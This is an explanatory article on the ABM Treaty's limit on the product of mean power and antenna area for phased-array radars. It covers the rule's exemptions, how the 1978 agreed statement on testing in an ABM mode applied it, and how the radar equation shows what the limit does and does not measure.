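# The power-aperture limit on large phased-array radars in the ABM Treaty

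## The ABM Treaty and why it limited radars

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to defend their whole territories against long-range nuclear missiles. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It entered into force that October and ended on 13 June 2002, six months after President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States was leaving, according to the chronology in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *ABM Treaty*.

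An ABM system in 1972 consisted of interceptor missiles, the launchers that fired them, and radars that found incoming warheads and guided the interceptors toward them. The treaty restricted all three. Its limits on interceptors and launchers were mostly simple counts, but its rules on radars were more technical. One of them limited the product of a radar's average radiated power and its antenna area.

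### Why a defense could look like a threat

By 1964 Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense, was arguing that stability between the United States and the Soviet Union should rest on "assured destruction", the US ability to destroy a large fraction of Soviet cities and industry even after an all-out Soviet first strike. As *Strategic Defensive Arms Control*, a chapter on the treaty published by the US National Academies, describes the policy, the Soviet Union would inevitably acquire the same ability, and each government would then hold back from attacking because it could not avoid retaliation.

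A nationwide missile defense upsets this arrangement even if it works badly. Suppose one side has 1,600 missiles and the other has 500 interceptors. The interceptors would hardly matter against a full attack. But if the side with the interceptors strikes first and destroys all but 300 of the missiles, it might stop most of those launched in retaliation. The defense is therefore most useful to the country that strikes first, and the other country has to plan for a first strike whatever its rival intends.

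An attacker can respond to a missile defense by adding warheads, and opponents of ABM deployment in the 1960s argued that these would cost the attacker much less than the defense cost the defender. McNamara's response to Soviet defenses was to put several independently aimed warheads on each American missile. Earlier plans had relied on decoys and chaff (clouds of metal strips that confuse radar), which might not have fooled the defense, whereas a heavy attack with multiple warheads would certainly have overwhelmed it. The National Academies chapter attributes the American decision to develop these warheads largely to the ABM system that the Soviet Union was building around Moscow, which is some evidence for the arms race that the theory predicted.

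Officials in both governments changed their positions on limiting missile defenses. When President Lyndon Johnson and McNamara argued for limits to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, Kosygin still seemed reluctant. Declassified American papers collected in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) show Soviet opinion shifting. By January 1970, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, was reporting to Nixon that the chief Soviet negotiator worried that ABM systems were destabilizing. Kissinger's position also changed. In May 1969 he advised Nixon that a ban on ABMs was probably not in the American interest, because it would make it easier for the Soviet Union to retaliate against an American first strike. But in June 1972 he defended the treaty to Congress, arguing that limits on defense reduced the incentive to keep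 adding offensive missiles.

More practical motives also made the treaty easier to agree on, since both governments doubted that the systems they were giving up would work against the other. Congress disliked paying for Safeguard, the ABM program that Nixon announced in March 1969, and its first phase survived a Senate vote that August only because the vice president broke a tie. In 1970, CIA analysts noted that Moscow had cut back its own ABM plans, probably because it recognized that a determined attack could saturate or exhaust the system.

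### What the treaty allowed

The central promise, in Article I of the treaty text (1972), was that neither country would deploy ABM systems to defend its territory or "provide a base for such a defense". As exceptions, Article III allowed each side to defend one area around its capital and one area containing silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Each area could have a radius of 150 kilometers and no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors.

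Those numbers were small compared with the opposing missile forces. In its letter sending the treaty to Nixon, the State Department (1972) counted 1,054 operational American ICBM launchers and estimated about 1,618 Soviet ones, operational or under construction. Neither figure included missiles on submarines. An understanding between the delegations also required the centers of a country's two areas to be at least 1,300 kilometers apart, so that the areas could not merge into a regional defense.

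Around its capital, a country could place ABM radars in no more than six circular complexes, each at most three kilometers across. At its missile field, it could have two large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, and eighteen smaller ABM radars. Other articles banned ABM systems at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles, and prohibited giving air-defense missiles or other non-ABM equipment the ability to counter strategic missiles.

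Neither country wanted both of its sites. The Soviet Union was already defending Moscow and had started nothing at a missile field. The United States was building a site near Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota and had no ABM construction around Washington. It had also begun a second missile-field site near Malmstrom in Montana, which it had to give up. In a protocol signed on 3 July 1974, the two countries cut the allowance to one site each and let each country switch once to the other kind of location. The Soviet Union kept Moscow, while the United States kept the right to Grand Forks but soon shut the site down because it had concluded that one such site was of little military use by itself.

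### How radars ran a missile defense

A radar sends out pulses of radio waves and picks up their echoes. The direction of the beam gives a target's bearing, and the delay of the echo gives its distance. Missile defense uses these measurements for four tasks. In search, the radar sweeps its beam across a wide stretch of sky that is usually empty. In acquisition, it confirms that an echo comes from a real object and measures the object well enough to begin following it. In tracking, it measures the object repeatedly until a computer can predict its path. In guidance, it follows both the incoming warhead and the defender's interceptor, and sends the interceptor steering commands until it is close enough for its own warhead to destroy the incoming one.

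Safeguard divided these tasks between two radars, according to *Ballistic-Missile Defense Radars*, an article by Charles Johnson, the program's scientific and technical director. The Perimeter Acquisition Radar (PAR) searched for warheads at long range and detected them while they were still far above the atmosphere. The smaller Missile Site Radar (MSR) could also search, but its main job was precise tracking and guidance out to several hundred kilometers. It guided two nuclear-armed interceptors, the long-range Spartan for use above the atmosphere and the short-range Sprint for warheads that had already re-entered it. Everything from first detection to interception had to fit into some 10 to 20 minutes. *NIKE-X System*, Bell Laboratories' project history, says a typical Sprint interception happened about 12 kilometers up, roughly ten seconds after launch.

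Older radars could do this for only one warhead at a time. A conventional radar dish forms its beam by its curved shape, so the whole structure has to turn to point the beam elsewhere. In Nike-Zeus, the American system of the late 1950s and early 1960s, one dish tracked a single incoming target and a second tracked the interceptor sent against it, so ten simultaneous targets required ten pairs of radars. The designers judged that adding pairs was not a sensible way to meet a large attack, and they turned to phased arrays for Nike-X, the next program.

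A phased-array radar has a flat, fixed face covered with small antenna elements, several thousand of them in the PAR. All the elements radiate the same signal, but electronic phase shifters offset the waves slightly from one element to the next, so the waves reinforce each other in one direction and largely cancel in the rest. Changing the offsets steers the beam. Because nothing has to move, a computer can point the beam at one warhead, then at another on the far side of the radar's field of view, and then return to searching, all within a small fraction of a second. However, a fixed face covers only part of the horizon, so designers generally gave the MSR four faces.

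For Johnson, a serious defense was inconceivable without phased arrays. Nike-Zeus had already shown that one missile could intercept another, but it was unclear whether a system could complete tens or hundreds of interceptions almost at once while tracking perhaps thousands of objects, many of them decoys, through the interference from nuclear explosions. Phased arrays did not settle that question, and many scientists continued to doubt that Safeguard would work in a real attack.

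### Why the radars drew special limits

A nationwide defense needed few large radars. The full Safeguard plan, as Johnson laid it out, had seven PARs around the edge of the country and twelve batteries of interceptors, each with an MSR. The interceptors depended completely on these radars. Scientists who opposed Safeguard called the few, rather fragile radars the weakest link in the system because an attacker could target them first. A negotiator could also conclude from this dependence that limiting the number and placement of the radars would limit the size of the defense.

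They also took years to build. Prospective contractors received the requirements for the MSR in October 1963, and the first study phase began the following January, according to *Missile Site Radar*, another chapter of the Bell Laboratories history. The MSR near Grand Forks was still under construction when Nixon and Brezhnev signed the treaty more than eight years later. Developing the radar and changing plans took up much of that time, and a second copy would have gone faster. But even a copy required a large hardened building, and according to Johnson, such buildings made up a major fraction of the cost of the whole radar.

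A country could make interceptors in a factory and keep them in a warehouse, so the speed of any buildup depended on radars. A government without suitable radars across its territory would first have to spend years building them, and its rival could watch the construction. A government that already had them could add interceptors comparatively quickly, perhaps before its rival had time to respond. Article I's promise not to provide a "base" for a nationwide defense was aimed at this danger. The State Department read it as covering ABM radars and also "ABM-capable radars deployed for other purposes".

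Large radars were easy to watch, which mattered because the treaty provided for no inspectors. Under Article XII, each country checked on the other with its own "national technical means", meaning photographic satellites, the interception of radio signals and other ways of collecting evidence without entering the other's territory. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's means, for example by tampering with a satellite in orbit. Each also promised not to impede them through deliberate concealment, although neither had to change its existing construction practices. Large radars were much easier to check this way than missiles stored indoors, because each was the size of a large building, took years to build in the open and then emitted powerful signals.

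Article XIII set up the Standing Consultative Commission to handle disagreements over what satellite photographs showed. There, American and Soviet representatives could raise questions about compliance, volunteer information, and discuss ambiguous situations. The State Department expected one side to bring up something its satellites had photographed and the other to supply facts to clear it up. The commission could also consider new interpretations of the treaty and proposals for amending it. It had no independent judge, so it could settle a dispute only if both governments agreed.

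The hardest problem was that a radar's construction did not determine its purpose. Some Soviet radars had an obvious role, such as the one southwest of Moscow that Western analysts called Dog House, which found targets for the interceptors that defended the capital. The role of Hen House, their name for a series of large Soviet early-warning radars, was less clear. These radars were meant to report an attack, but detecting an attack is also the first step in defending against it. In a July 1970 statement preserved among the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), the American delegation declared that the Hen Houses had "a significant ABM potential" because they could detect and track warheads at great distances. It added that the United States would object if the Soviet Union strengthened the anti-aircraft missile defenses around them.

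Banning every such radar was out of the question. Both countries wanted early warning, and both used large radars to follow satellites and to observe each other's missile tests. For early warning the negotiators found an answer in geography. Under Article VI, new early-warning radars had to stand on the periphery of a country and face outward, where they could see an attack coming but would be poorly placed to manage a battle over the interior. (The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, later became the great dispute over this rule.)

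The rules on where radars could be located did not cover a large phased array in the middle of the country that its owner said was for air defense or air traffic control. The State Department acknowledged in its letter that above a certain size such a radar would be inherently capable of ABM use, whatever its owner had built it for. The two countries therefore agreed, in Agreed Statement F, not to deploy phased-array radars whose mean emitted power multiplied by antenna area exceeded three million watt-square-meters, with a few exceptions. The statement was one of the interpretations that the heads of both delegations initialed on the day of signature.

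## What the three-million rule said and what it exempted

The three-million figure comes from two of the seven interpretations, now lettered A to G, that the delegations initialed alongside the treaty. The treaty's articles give no figure for how powerful a radar may be. Both interpretations concern a radar's "potential", the delegations' term for its mean emitted power multiplied by its antenna area.

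Mean emitted power counts the time between pulses, when the radar is not transmitting, so it is much lower than the power of a single pulse. A radar that radiates one megawatt during its pulses but transmits only 3 percent of the time has a mean power of 30 kilowatts. If its antenna has an area of 100 square meters, the product of power in watts and area in square meters is three million. A radar with a mean power of 10 kilowatts and an antenna of 300 square meters has the same product.

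### One number with two uses

Article III allowed two large phased-array ABM radars at a missile field, comparable in potential to those that existed or were under construction at such a site on the day of signature. Only the United States had such a site, so the comparison was with the two radars near Grand Forks, the PAR and the MSR. In Agreed Statement B, the delegations agreed that the potential of the smaller one, which the State Department identified as the MSR, "is considered for purposes of the Treaty to be three million".

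That wording made the figure a stipulation. It would hold even if the real MSR radiated somewhat more or less, and neither government had to measure the radar or publish its specifications. The delegations gave no figure for the PAR, so a replacement for it had only to be "comparable", and it was unclear what that meant in practice.

Article III allowed a missile field two large radars and up to eighteen other ABM radars, each with less potential than the MSR, the smaller of the two large ones. Statement B therefore set the MSR's potential at three million, and each of the eighteen had to be below that figure. A nineteenth small radar would have broken the rule however weak it was. The three-million limit did not apply around a national capital, where a country could install any number of ABM radars of any size inside its six permitted complexes.

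At a missile field, three million separated small ABM radars from large ones. Agreed Statement F applied the same number to phased arrays outside the ABM sites, including those unrelated to missile defense. A country could build these arrays freely below that number but needed an exemption above it.

Using one number for both made some sense. The MSR was designed to track warheads and guide interceptors, so a phased array with a larger product might be able to take its place, at least by this one measure. The delegations did not write that reasoning into the statements. The two limits also differed slightly in wording. The eighteen small radars had to be below three million, while Statement F barred only radars above it, so a radar of exactly three million was too large to be one of the eighteen but small enough for air defense.

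The missile-field rule soon lost most of its practical effect. Under the 1974 protocol the Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow, where the three-million limit did not apply, and the United States shut down Grand Forks. Statement F continued to bind both countries everywhere else.

In its June 1972 letter, the State Department based Statement F on the "inherent capacity for ABM use" of large phased arrays. It also tied the rule to Article I, since the limit would keep such radars from becoming the base for a nationwide defense. An online transcription of the letter gives the limit as "the million watt-square meters", evidently a misprint for "three million".

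Under this reasoning, even if a government built a network of large arrays intending only to guide airliners or watch for bombers, its rival would still have to worry about what those radars could do later. Air defense was an especially difficult case because it would put powerful radars near cities and military bases across the interior, often next to batteries of anti-aircraft missiles. The department also assured Nixon that the rule would not affect any non-ABM radar the United States was then planning to deploy.

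### The exceptions

Statement F exempted five groups of radars. For some, the treaty specified where the radar had to be located, which a satellite could check. For others, the exemption depended only on the radar's purpose.

The rule exempted ABM radars at the sites permitted by Article III, within the limits that the article set for each site. A photograph could show whether a large array stood inside one of the complexes around Moscow or hundreds of kilometers away.

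Article IV exempted ABM equipment used for development or testing, as long as it stayed within "current or additionally agreed test ranges". It limited each country to 15 ABM launchers at its ranges but did not limit radars there, and the treaty did not name the ranges. In April 1972 the American delegation listed them as White Sands in New Mexico, Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific and, on the Soviet side, an area near Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan. It added that neither country could place ABM components at any other range without prior agreement. In its reply, recorded in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements Regarding the Treaty*, the Soviet delegation did not repeat the list. It agreed that there was a common understanding of what a test range was, called the phrase about additional ranges "sufficiently clear", and said that national means could identify the existing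 ones.

Early-warning radars were exempt and could have any power if they met the conditions of Article VI, which required new ones to stand along the periphery of the national territory and face outward. Existing early-warning radars could stay where they were, but neither country could build new ones in a third country, because those would not be on its own periphery. The exemption covered only radars for early warning, but a large array in the right place and facing the right way fitted that purpose, and a rival could check its position and direction from photographs. The exemption was weak because the negotiators did not specify how close to the border a radar had to be to count as on the "periphery".

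The other two exemptions had no such conditions. A country could deploy a phased array of any size, anywhere on its territory and facing in any direction, if the radar was for tracking satellites and debris in orbit or for checking the other side's compliance with its agreements, for example by watching its missile tests. Statement F did not require a government to announce such a radar, explain it or show that it was used for an exempt purpose.

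These two exemptions are hard to reconcile with the State Department's reasoning about air defense. If a large array has an inherent capacity for ABM use when it guides airliners, it has the same capacity when it tracks satellites. The two cases differed because both governments wanted space-tracking and verification radars and expected to need few of them, whereas an air-defense network could require dozens. That was a reasonable ground for an exemption, but it left each side relying on the other's word about the most powerful radars that either might build inland.

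### Testing "in an ABM mode"

Radars below three million still faced some restrictions. Article VI prohibited both countries from giving non-ABM radars the ability to counter strategic missiles and from testing them "in an ABM mode". The second prohibition was potentially severe because Article II's definition of an ABM radar covered both radars built and deployed for an ABM role and any radar "of a type" that its owner tested in an ABM mode after the treaty was signed. One forbidden test could therefore make every radar of the same type count as an ABM radar, which the country could keep only at its permitted sites and test ranges.

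The treaty did not define testing "in an ABM mode." On 7 April 1972 the American delegation offered its own criteria. It would regard a radar as tested in an ABM mode if the radar took measurements of a cooperative target (one the tester had launched for the purpose) re-entering the atmosphere on a path like that of a strategic missile, or if it took measurements in conjunction with the test of an ABM interceptor or ABM radar at the same range. The criteria exempted radars used for range safety or for instrumentation, which means recording the flight of a missile or aircraft under test so that engineers can study its performance. The Soviet delegation did not join the statement, so the statement showed how the United States would judge Soviet conduct but did not bind the Soviet Union.

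The exemption for instrumentation left obvious room for disagreement. In 1972 the American delegation accepted that instrumentation radars could be located outside the ABM test ranges if they were not phased arrays. The Soviet delegation replied that the treaty did not limit the use of "non-ABM radars" for instrumentation, wording that could include phased arrays. The two countries returned to the subject in the Standing Consultative Commission after the United States objected to the Soviet use of air-defense radars at Sary Shagan.

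On 1 November 1978 they initialed a new agreed statement on the meaning of testing in an ABM mode. The American commissioner, Buchheim, in *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* (1978), and the Soviet commissioner, Ustinov, in *Statement by Commissioner Ustinov* (1978), then explained parts of it in identical words. The term would not apply to radars that a country built and used only as instrumentation for testing weapons or other military equipment. In return, the two governments agreed on where such radars could stand:

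- Phased arrays above three million could stand only at the ABM test ranges covered by Article IV.
- Phased arrays at or below three million that took measurements of strategic missiles in flight could also stand at the places toward which a country launched such missiles in tests.
- Phased arrays at or below three million that did not measure strategic missiles could stand anywhere, and so could instrumentation radars that were not phased arrays.

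The three-million figure thus gained a third use, which was to sort instrumentation radars. The 1978 rules also settled the ambiguity of 1972 with a compromise that allowed phased arrays outside the ABM ranges, as the Soviet wording had implied, but only small ones.

Buchheim and Ustinov also dealt with radars that detected a missile without being meant to. Both accepted that ABM, early-warning, space-tracking, verification and instrumentation radars could all track strategic missiles in normal operation, and called this a function "inherent to them". A missile might also pass through the field of view of other radars, including phased arrays. The two governments agreed not to equate this with tracking or to treat it as evidence of a forbidden test. That protected ordinary air-defense and air-traffic radars from accusations based on where a missile happened to fly. But each side would also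 have to work out, from outside, whether a radar had followed the missile or merely been pointing in its direction. Buchheim and Ustinov left doubtful cases to the commission on which they sat.

### Applying the rule

Taken together, the articles, the agreed statements and the 1978 explanations amount to a series of questions about any new radar:

1. Is it an ABM radar, either because its owner built it for that role or because its owner has tested the type in an ABM mode? If so, it may stand only at a permitted ABM site, within the limits there, or at an ABM test range.
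2. Is it for early warning of a missile attack? If so, it must stand on the country's periphery and face outward, but it may be of any size.
3. Is it a phased array? If not, Statement F does not apply.
4. Is its product above three million? If not, it may generally stand anywhere, although an instrumentation radar that measures strategic missiles must follow the 1978 rules.
5. Does it track objects in space or serve as a means of verification? If so, it may stand anywhere. If it is an instrumentation radar, it may stand at an ABM test range. Statement F bars any other phased array that has reached this question.

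Four invented radars show how the questions work.

| Radar | Mean power | Antenna area | Product | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air-defense array | 20 kW | 40 m² | 0.8 million | Near an inland city |
| Air-traffic array | 50 kW | 100 m² | 5 million | At a large airport |
| Early-warning array | 200 kW | 600 m² | 120 million | On the north coast, facing outward |
| Satellite-tracking array | 200 kW | 600 m² | 120 million | 700 km inland |

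The air-defense array passes at the fourth question because its power-aperture product is well below the limit, so its owner could build a hundred copies. But if engineers used one at a missile range to measure their own test warheads during re-entry, they would have tested it in an ABM mode by the American criteria of 1972. All hundred copies would then become ABM radars in places where the treaty did not allow them.

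The air-traffic array is illegal. Its civilian purpose does not exempt it, and moving it to the coast would not either, because it is not an early-warning radar. The owner could comply by building it with a 30-kilowatt transmitter, which would reduce its power-aperture product to exactly three million.

The early-warning array is legal even though its power-aperture product is forty times the limit. The answer to the second question is enough to establish this, so nobody needs to estimate the radar's power. If the owner built the same radar inland, or pointed it across the country, it would violate Article VI.

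The satellite-tracking array is the same machine in an inland location of this kind. It is legal under the fifth question if it is really for tracking satellites, but illegal under the second if it is for early warning. The power and antenna area are identical in both cases, so measuring them more accurately would not settle whether the radar is legal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984) described a real Soviet radar this way, as clearly inconsistent with the location rule if it was for early warning but clearly permitted if it was for tracking satellites.

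### What the rule left out

Statement F did not cover mechanically steered radars of any power. This exemption was sensible because they were much less useful than phased arrays against many warheads at once. Article III still applied to mechanically steered radars built for an ABM role. Around Moscow, new ones had to be inside the six complexes, although Agreed Statement A let the Soviet Union keep those already operating elsewhere in the area.

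More important, the limit applied to each radar separately. A country could deploy ten phased arrays of 2.9 million each without breaking Statement F, and no clause limited their combined power-aperture product. The main protection against such a network was the ban on testing in an ABM mode, because a government would have to rely on radars it had never tried against the targets they would face in a war. Article I's ban on a "base" for a nationwide defense offered some protection too, but it set no numerical limit. To accuse a rival of building such a base from small radars, a government would have had to argue about the purpose of the whole network, which Statement F had made unnecessary for individual radars.

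The delegations also did not write down how to measure the two quantities. For power, they did not specify the averaging period or whether to count a radar's normal output or its maximum. An array of 100 square meters whose transmitter usually runs at 20 kilowatts but can sustain 60 would have a product of two million in everyday use and six million at full power. The phrase "having a potential" suggests counting capacity, while "emitted" suggests counting actual output.

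"Antenna area" was no clearer. The statements did not specify which antenna to measure when a radar transmits from one and receives with another, or how many faces to count when it has several. The MSR near Grand Forks had four faces, each about 13 feet in diameter according to *Missile Site Radar*, or roughly 12 square meters. For a radar with those dimensions, a product of three million corresponds to a mean power of about 240 kilowatts if only one face counts, or about 60 kilowatts if all four do. This made no difference for the MSR itself, because Statement B had fixed its value by agreement, but the choice could change the product by a factor of four for any other radar with four faces.

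## Why mean power times antenna area measures a radar's search ability

The product of mean power and antenna area comes from the equation engineers use to calculate how far away a radar can find a target in an unknown location. Johnson gave a shortened form when he explained the design of the PAR, and O'Donnell (2002) taught the full version in a lecture for MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The equation can be derived simply by tracking the radar's energy to the target and back.

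### Following the energy out and back

If a radar has a mean power of P watts and takes t seconds to search its whole region of sky once, it radiates P × t joules per search. A radar with a mean power of 30 kilowatts that completes a search every ten seconds therefore radiates 300,000 joules per search.

It has to spread this energy over the region it is searching. Engineers measure such a region by its solid angle, W, in steradians. A complete sphere has 4π steradians, or about 12.6, and a sector that stretches a third of the way around the horizon and 30 degrees up from it has about one. At a distance of R meters, a region of solid angle W has an area of W × R² square meters. If the radar spreads its energy evenly, the energy reaching each square meter during one search is

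P t / (W R²)

A target intercepts some of this energy and scatters it. Its radar cross-section, s, is the area that would account for the echo if the target scattered everything that hit it equally in all directions. A cone seen from the front deflects most of the energy sideways, so a warhead's cross-section can be much smaller than its physical size. By the time the echo gets back to the radar, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πR². An antenna with an area of A square meters then collects

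P A s t / (4π W R⁴)

The energy spreads out on the way to the target and again on the way back. Each trip contributes a factor of R², so the range appears to the fourth power.

This faint echo has to stand out from the random electrical noise in the receiver. The noise energy is k × T, where T is the noise temperature of the receiving system and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The radar also loses some of its signal in its own circuits, in the atmosphere and through imperfect processing, and a factor L covers these losses. Dividing signal by noise gives the search form of the radar equation:

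S/N = P A s t / (4π k T L W R⁴)

The wavelength does not appear in this measure of search ability, even though it determines how narrow a beam an antenna can form. A comparison of two radars shows why. Each has a mean power of 30 kilowatts and an antenna of 100 square meters, but one works at a wavelength of 10 centimeters and the other at 70 centimeters. A beam covers a solid angle of roughly the wavelength squared divided by the antenna area. The 10-centimeter radar therefore must point its beam in 10,000 directions to cover one steradian, and in a ten-second search it can spend one millisecond on each. The 70-centimeter radar needs only about 200 directions and can spend 49 milliseconds on each. The narrower beam is 49 times as intense but stays on the target for 1/49 of the time, so the target receives the same energy from both radars.

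For the same reason, a larger transmitting antenna does not help with search. The antenna area in the equation is the area that collects the echo. The PAR's designers therefore first planned a receiving antenna about 30 meters across and a much smaller one for transmitting. According to Johnson, they changed to a single shared antenna because the radar also had to track many objects, which benefits from a large transmitting antenna, and because one antenna allowed a smaller building.

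The builder cannot control most of the other quantities in the equation. The attacker determines the radar cross-section by choosing the warhead, and the radar's task largely determines how much sky it must search and how quickly. The builder can reduce noise and losses only to a limited extent, whereas power and area can keep rising if the builder spends more money.

Wavelength still affects search ability, because a warhead's cross-section depends on it. Johnson gave the cross-section of a cone seen from the front as proportional to the wavelength squared, which favors long wavelengths for search as long as they remain shorter than the target. In 1967, the PAR's engineers moved the radar to a shorter wavelength to reduce the blinding effect of nuclear explosions in the upper atmosphere. According to *Perimeter Acquisition Radar*, another chapter of the Bell Laboratories history, warheads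 reflected less at the new wavelength, so the radar needed a larger power-aperture product and four times the transmitter power. Two radars with equal products are therefore equally good at search only if their targets have the same cross-section.

### The range of a three-million radar

To see what the treaty's figure meant in practice, take a radar with a product of exactly three million. Let it search one steradian every ten seconds for a warhead with a cross-section of 0.1 square meters, with a noise temperature of 500 kelvins, a loss factor of 10 and a required signal-to-noise ratio of 20. The last three values are realistic. Lewis and Postol (2012), in *Radar Range Calculations for the AN/TPY-2...*, cite an American Physical Society study of missile defense that used almost the same ones. Solving the equation for range gives

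R⁴ = (3,000,000 × 0.1 × 10) / (4π × 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 500 × 10 × 1 × 20) ≈ 1.73 × 10²³

and R is about 645 kilometers. This is consistent with the "several hundred kilometers" that Johnson gave for the MSR. If the radar has a 30-kilowatt transmitter and a 100-square-meter antenna, it radiates 300,000 joules per search and has about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules of echo left after losses, twenty times the energy of the noise.

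A warhead traveling at 7 kilometers per second covers 645 kilometers in about 90 seconds. The defense may have only about 80 seconds, because the warhead moves 70 kilometers between searches. That is still enough for an interceptor like Sprint, which needed only about ten seconds of flight.

It is far too little for a long-range interceptor. For a typical interception by Zeus, the missile from which Spartan was developed, *NIKE-X System* gives a flight time of about 300 seconds to a point nearly 600 kilometers away. The warhead would travel 2,100 kilometers in that time, so the radar would have to detect it about 2,700 kilometers out. Under the assumptions of the example, that requires a product of around 900 million, or 300 times the limit. A radar that searched only a narrow band above the horizon would need less, but still far more than three million. This is why Safeguard needed the PAR,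 and no radar within the three-million limit could have done the PAR's job.

### What the fourth root means for a legal line

Because the range appears to the fourth power, it grows very slowly as the product increases. According to the lecture notes *RADAR Equation*, a radar needs sixteen times the mean power to double its search range. The table uses the worked example's assumptions and changes only the product.

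| Power-aperture product | Search range | Warhead's flight time to the radar |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 million | 363 km | 52 seconds |
| 3 million | 645 km | 92 seconds |
| 30 million | 1,147 km | 164 seconds |
| 300 million | 2,040 km | 291 seconds |

Increasing the product tenfold multiplies the range by 1.78. Range increases smoothly through the limit of three million. A radar with a product of 3.1 million can detect targets about 11 kilometers farther away than one with 2.9 million, which gives the defense an extra second and a half. Yet Agreed Statement F prohibited the larger radar inland and allowed the smaller one in any number.

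Because range grows only as the fourth root of the power-aperture product, a fixed limit on that product had some advantages. A government gained almost no range by exceeding the limit slightly, so small violations were hardly worth the political risk. To gain much range, it had to exceed the limit many times over, which would be harder to hide. Errors in estimating a rival's radar also mattered less, since an estimate that was wrong by a factor of two would change the calculated range by only 19 percent. The fourfold uncertainty over whether to count one face or all four changes the range by about 41 percent.

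The same errors could leave a radar's legality in doubt. If analysts knew only that a radar's product was between two and four million, they would know its search range fairly well but not whether it exceeded the limit. Because range grows slowly with the product, radars well below the limit also kept much of their ability. A radar at a tenth of the limit has 56 percent of the range of one at the limit.

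A larger product can also improve search at a fixed range. Ten times the product lets a radar search ten times as much sky in the same time, search the same sky ten times as often, or find a warhead with a tenth of the cross-section. In these respects the product directly measures search ability, and Johnson's version of the equation has the sky searched per second on one side. An attacker could cancel a tenfold increase in the defender's product by redesigning a warhead to return a tenth of the echo.

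### Why tracking follows a different formula

Once a radar has found a warhead, it no longer has to spread its energy across the sky. It can point its beam at the warhead for a short time, d. The radar then fills only the beam's own solid angle, roughly λ²/A, where λ is the wavelength. Putting that in place of W in the search equation, and d in place of t, gives the tracking form:

S/N = P A² s d / (4π k T L λ² R⁴)

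In tracking, the strength of the echo depends on the wavelength and on the square of the antenna's area. A larger antenna collects more of the echo, as it does in search, but it also concentrates more of the outgoing energy on the target. The power-aperture product includes only the first of these effects. A radar with 10 kilowatts and 300 square meters has the same product as one with 30 kilowatts and 100 square meters, but at the same wavelength it gets an echo three times as strong when tracking.

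The two radars are equal at search but have very different tracking ranges. With a tenth of a second on a target of 0.1 square meters and the other assumptions unchanged, the 10-centimeter radar can track out to about 2,040 kilometers and the 70-centimeter radar to about 770.

The 10-centimeter radar's advantage in accuracy is larger still. Mostly Missile Defense's *Estimating the Range of the Long Range Discrimination Radar* (2019) gives the error in measuring a target's direction as half the beamwidth divided by the square root of the signal-to-noise ratio. A shorter wavelength narrows the beam and strengthens the echo from a given target. At 610 kilometers, a single measurement would be off to the side by about 60 meters with the 10-centimeter radar and about 3 kilometers with the 70-centimeter radar.

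That comparison assumes the target has the same cross-section at both wavelengths. If the cross-section grows with the square of the wavelength, as Johnson's formula for a cone implies, the two echoes are equally strong. The 70-centimeter radar's error then falls to about 430 meters, still seven times as large as the other radar's. Real warheads probably fall between these two cases. Repeated measurements would reduce both radars' errors.

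The accuracy a defense needed depended on its interceptors. Spartan's large nuclear warhead could destroy a target from several kilometers away. Sprint carried a much smaller warhead and, as Johnson noted, therefore needed more precise tracking. A radar accurate enough for a long-range interceptor might be useless for a short-range one, even if its power-aperture product was larger.

A small radar can take advantage of this if its wavelength is short enough. Lewis and Postol estimated that a later American radar, with a 3-centimeter wavelength and a power-aperture product of only about 0.75 million watt-square meters, could detect a warhead of 0.01 square meters at 870 kilometers in a tenth of a second. A radar with that product would find the same warhead at only about 260 kilometers if it had to search a whole steradian under the assumptions of the worked example.

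### What else the product omits

A radar can track an object accurately without being able to tell whether it is a warhead. To help separate warheads from decoys, the designers of Nike-X gave its main radar, the Multifunction Array Radar, special pulse sequences. According to *NIKE-X System*, the most elaborate consisted of 32 short pulses with a bandwidth of 30 megahertz, enough to distinguish features about five meters apart in range. As the objects entered the atmosphere, the system would estimate their weights from their motion, since air resistance slows a light decoy more than a heavy warhead. A radar without suitable pulses and processing may be useless for this task, however large it is. Mostly Missile Defense describes Cobra Dane, a large American radar in Alaska, as able to track missiles but not to tell warheads from decoys.

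The product also doesn't account for the radar's computers. Johnson explained that the PAR needed about 100 measurements of each object, spread over several minutes, and that a processor took one or two milliseconds to update the object's predicted path after each one. A single processor could therefore follow more than 1,000 objects at once. With processors a hundredth as fast, the same antenna and transmitter could have followed only about ten objects per processor. The data-processing equipment made up only about 12 percent of the cost of a Safeguard radar, and it was indoors, so a country might have added it late without changing anything a satellite could photograph.

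Protection against nuclear explosions was more visible. Planners conceived the PAR in 1965 as an unprotected early-warning radar. After they assigned it to track warheads for Spartan, it had to keep working during an attack. The finished building in North Dakota had a front wall seven feet thick and contained more than 58,000 cubic yards of concrete. The concrete did not add to the radar's power-aperture product, so a civilian radar with the same power and antenna would have had the same product, though it might have stopped working after the first nearby explosion.

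A radar is also of little use for defense if it faces the wrong way. The PAR had a single face pointing almost due north, so it could not have detected a missile coming from the south.

Finally, a radar needs a link to interceptors. Engineers designed Sprint to take steering commands by radio from either the Multifunction Array Radar or the MSR, but developed the necessary equipment on the missile only for the MSR. Without equipment for the Multifunction Array Radar, that radar could not have guided a Sprint, even though it was more powerful. Working out whether a radar had such a link required knowledge of the missiles, the radio signals and the computers between them.

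### Where the product works and where it misleads

The power-aperture product is a good measure of a radar's ability to search and a fair measure of its ability to acquire targets. For tracking and guidance, it is useful mainly for comparing radars of similar wavelength and shape, and it does not indicate how well a radar can discriminate between objects.

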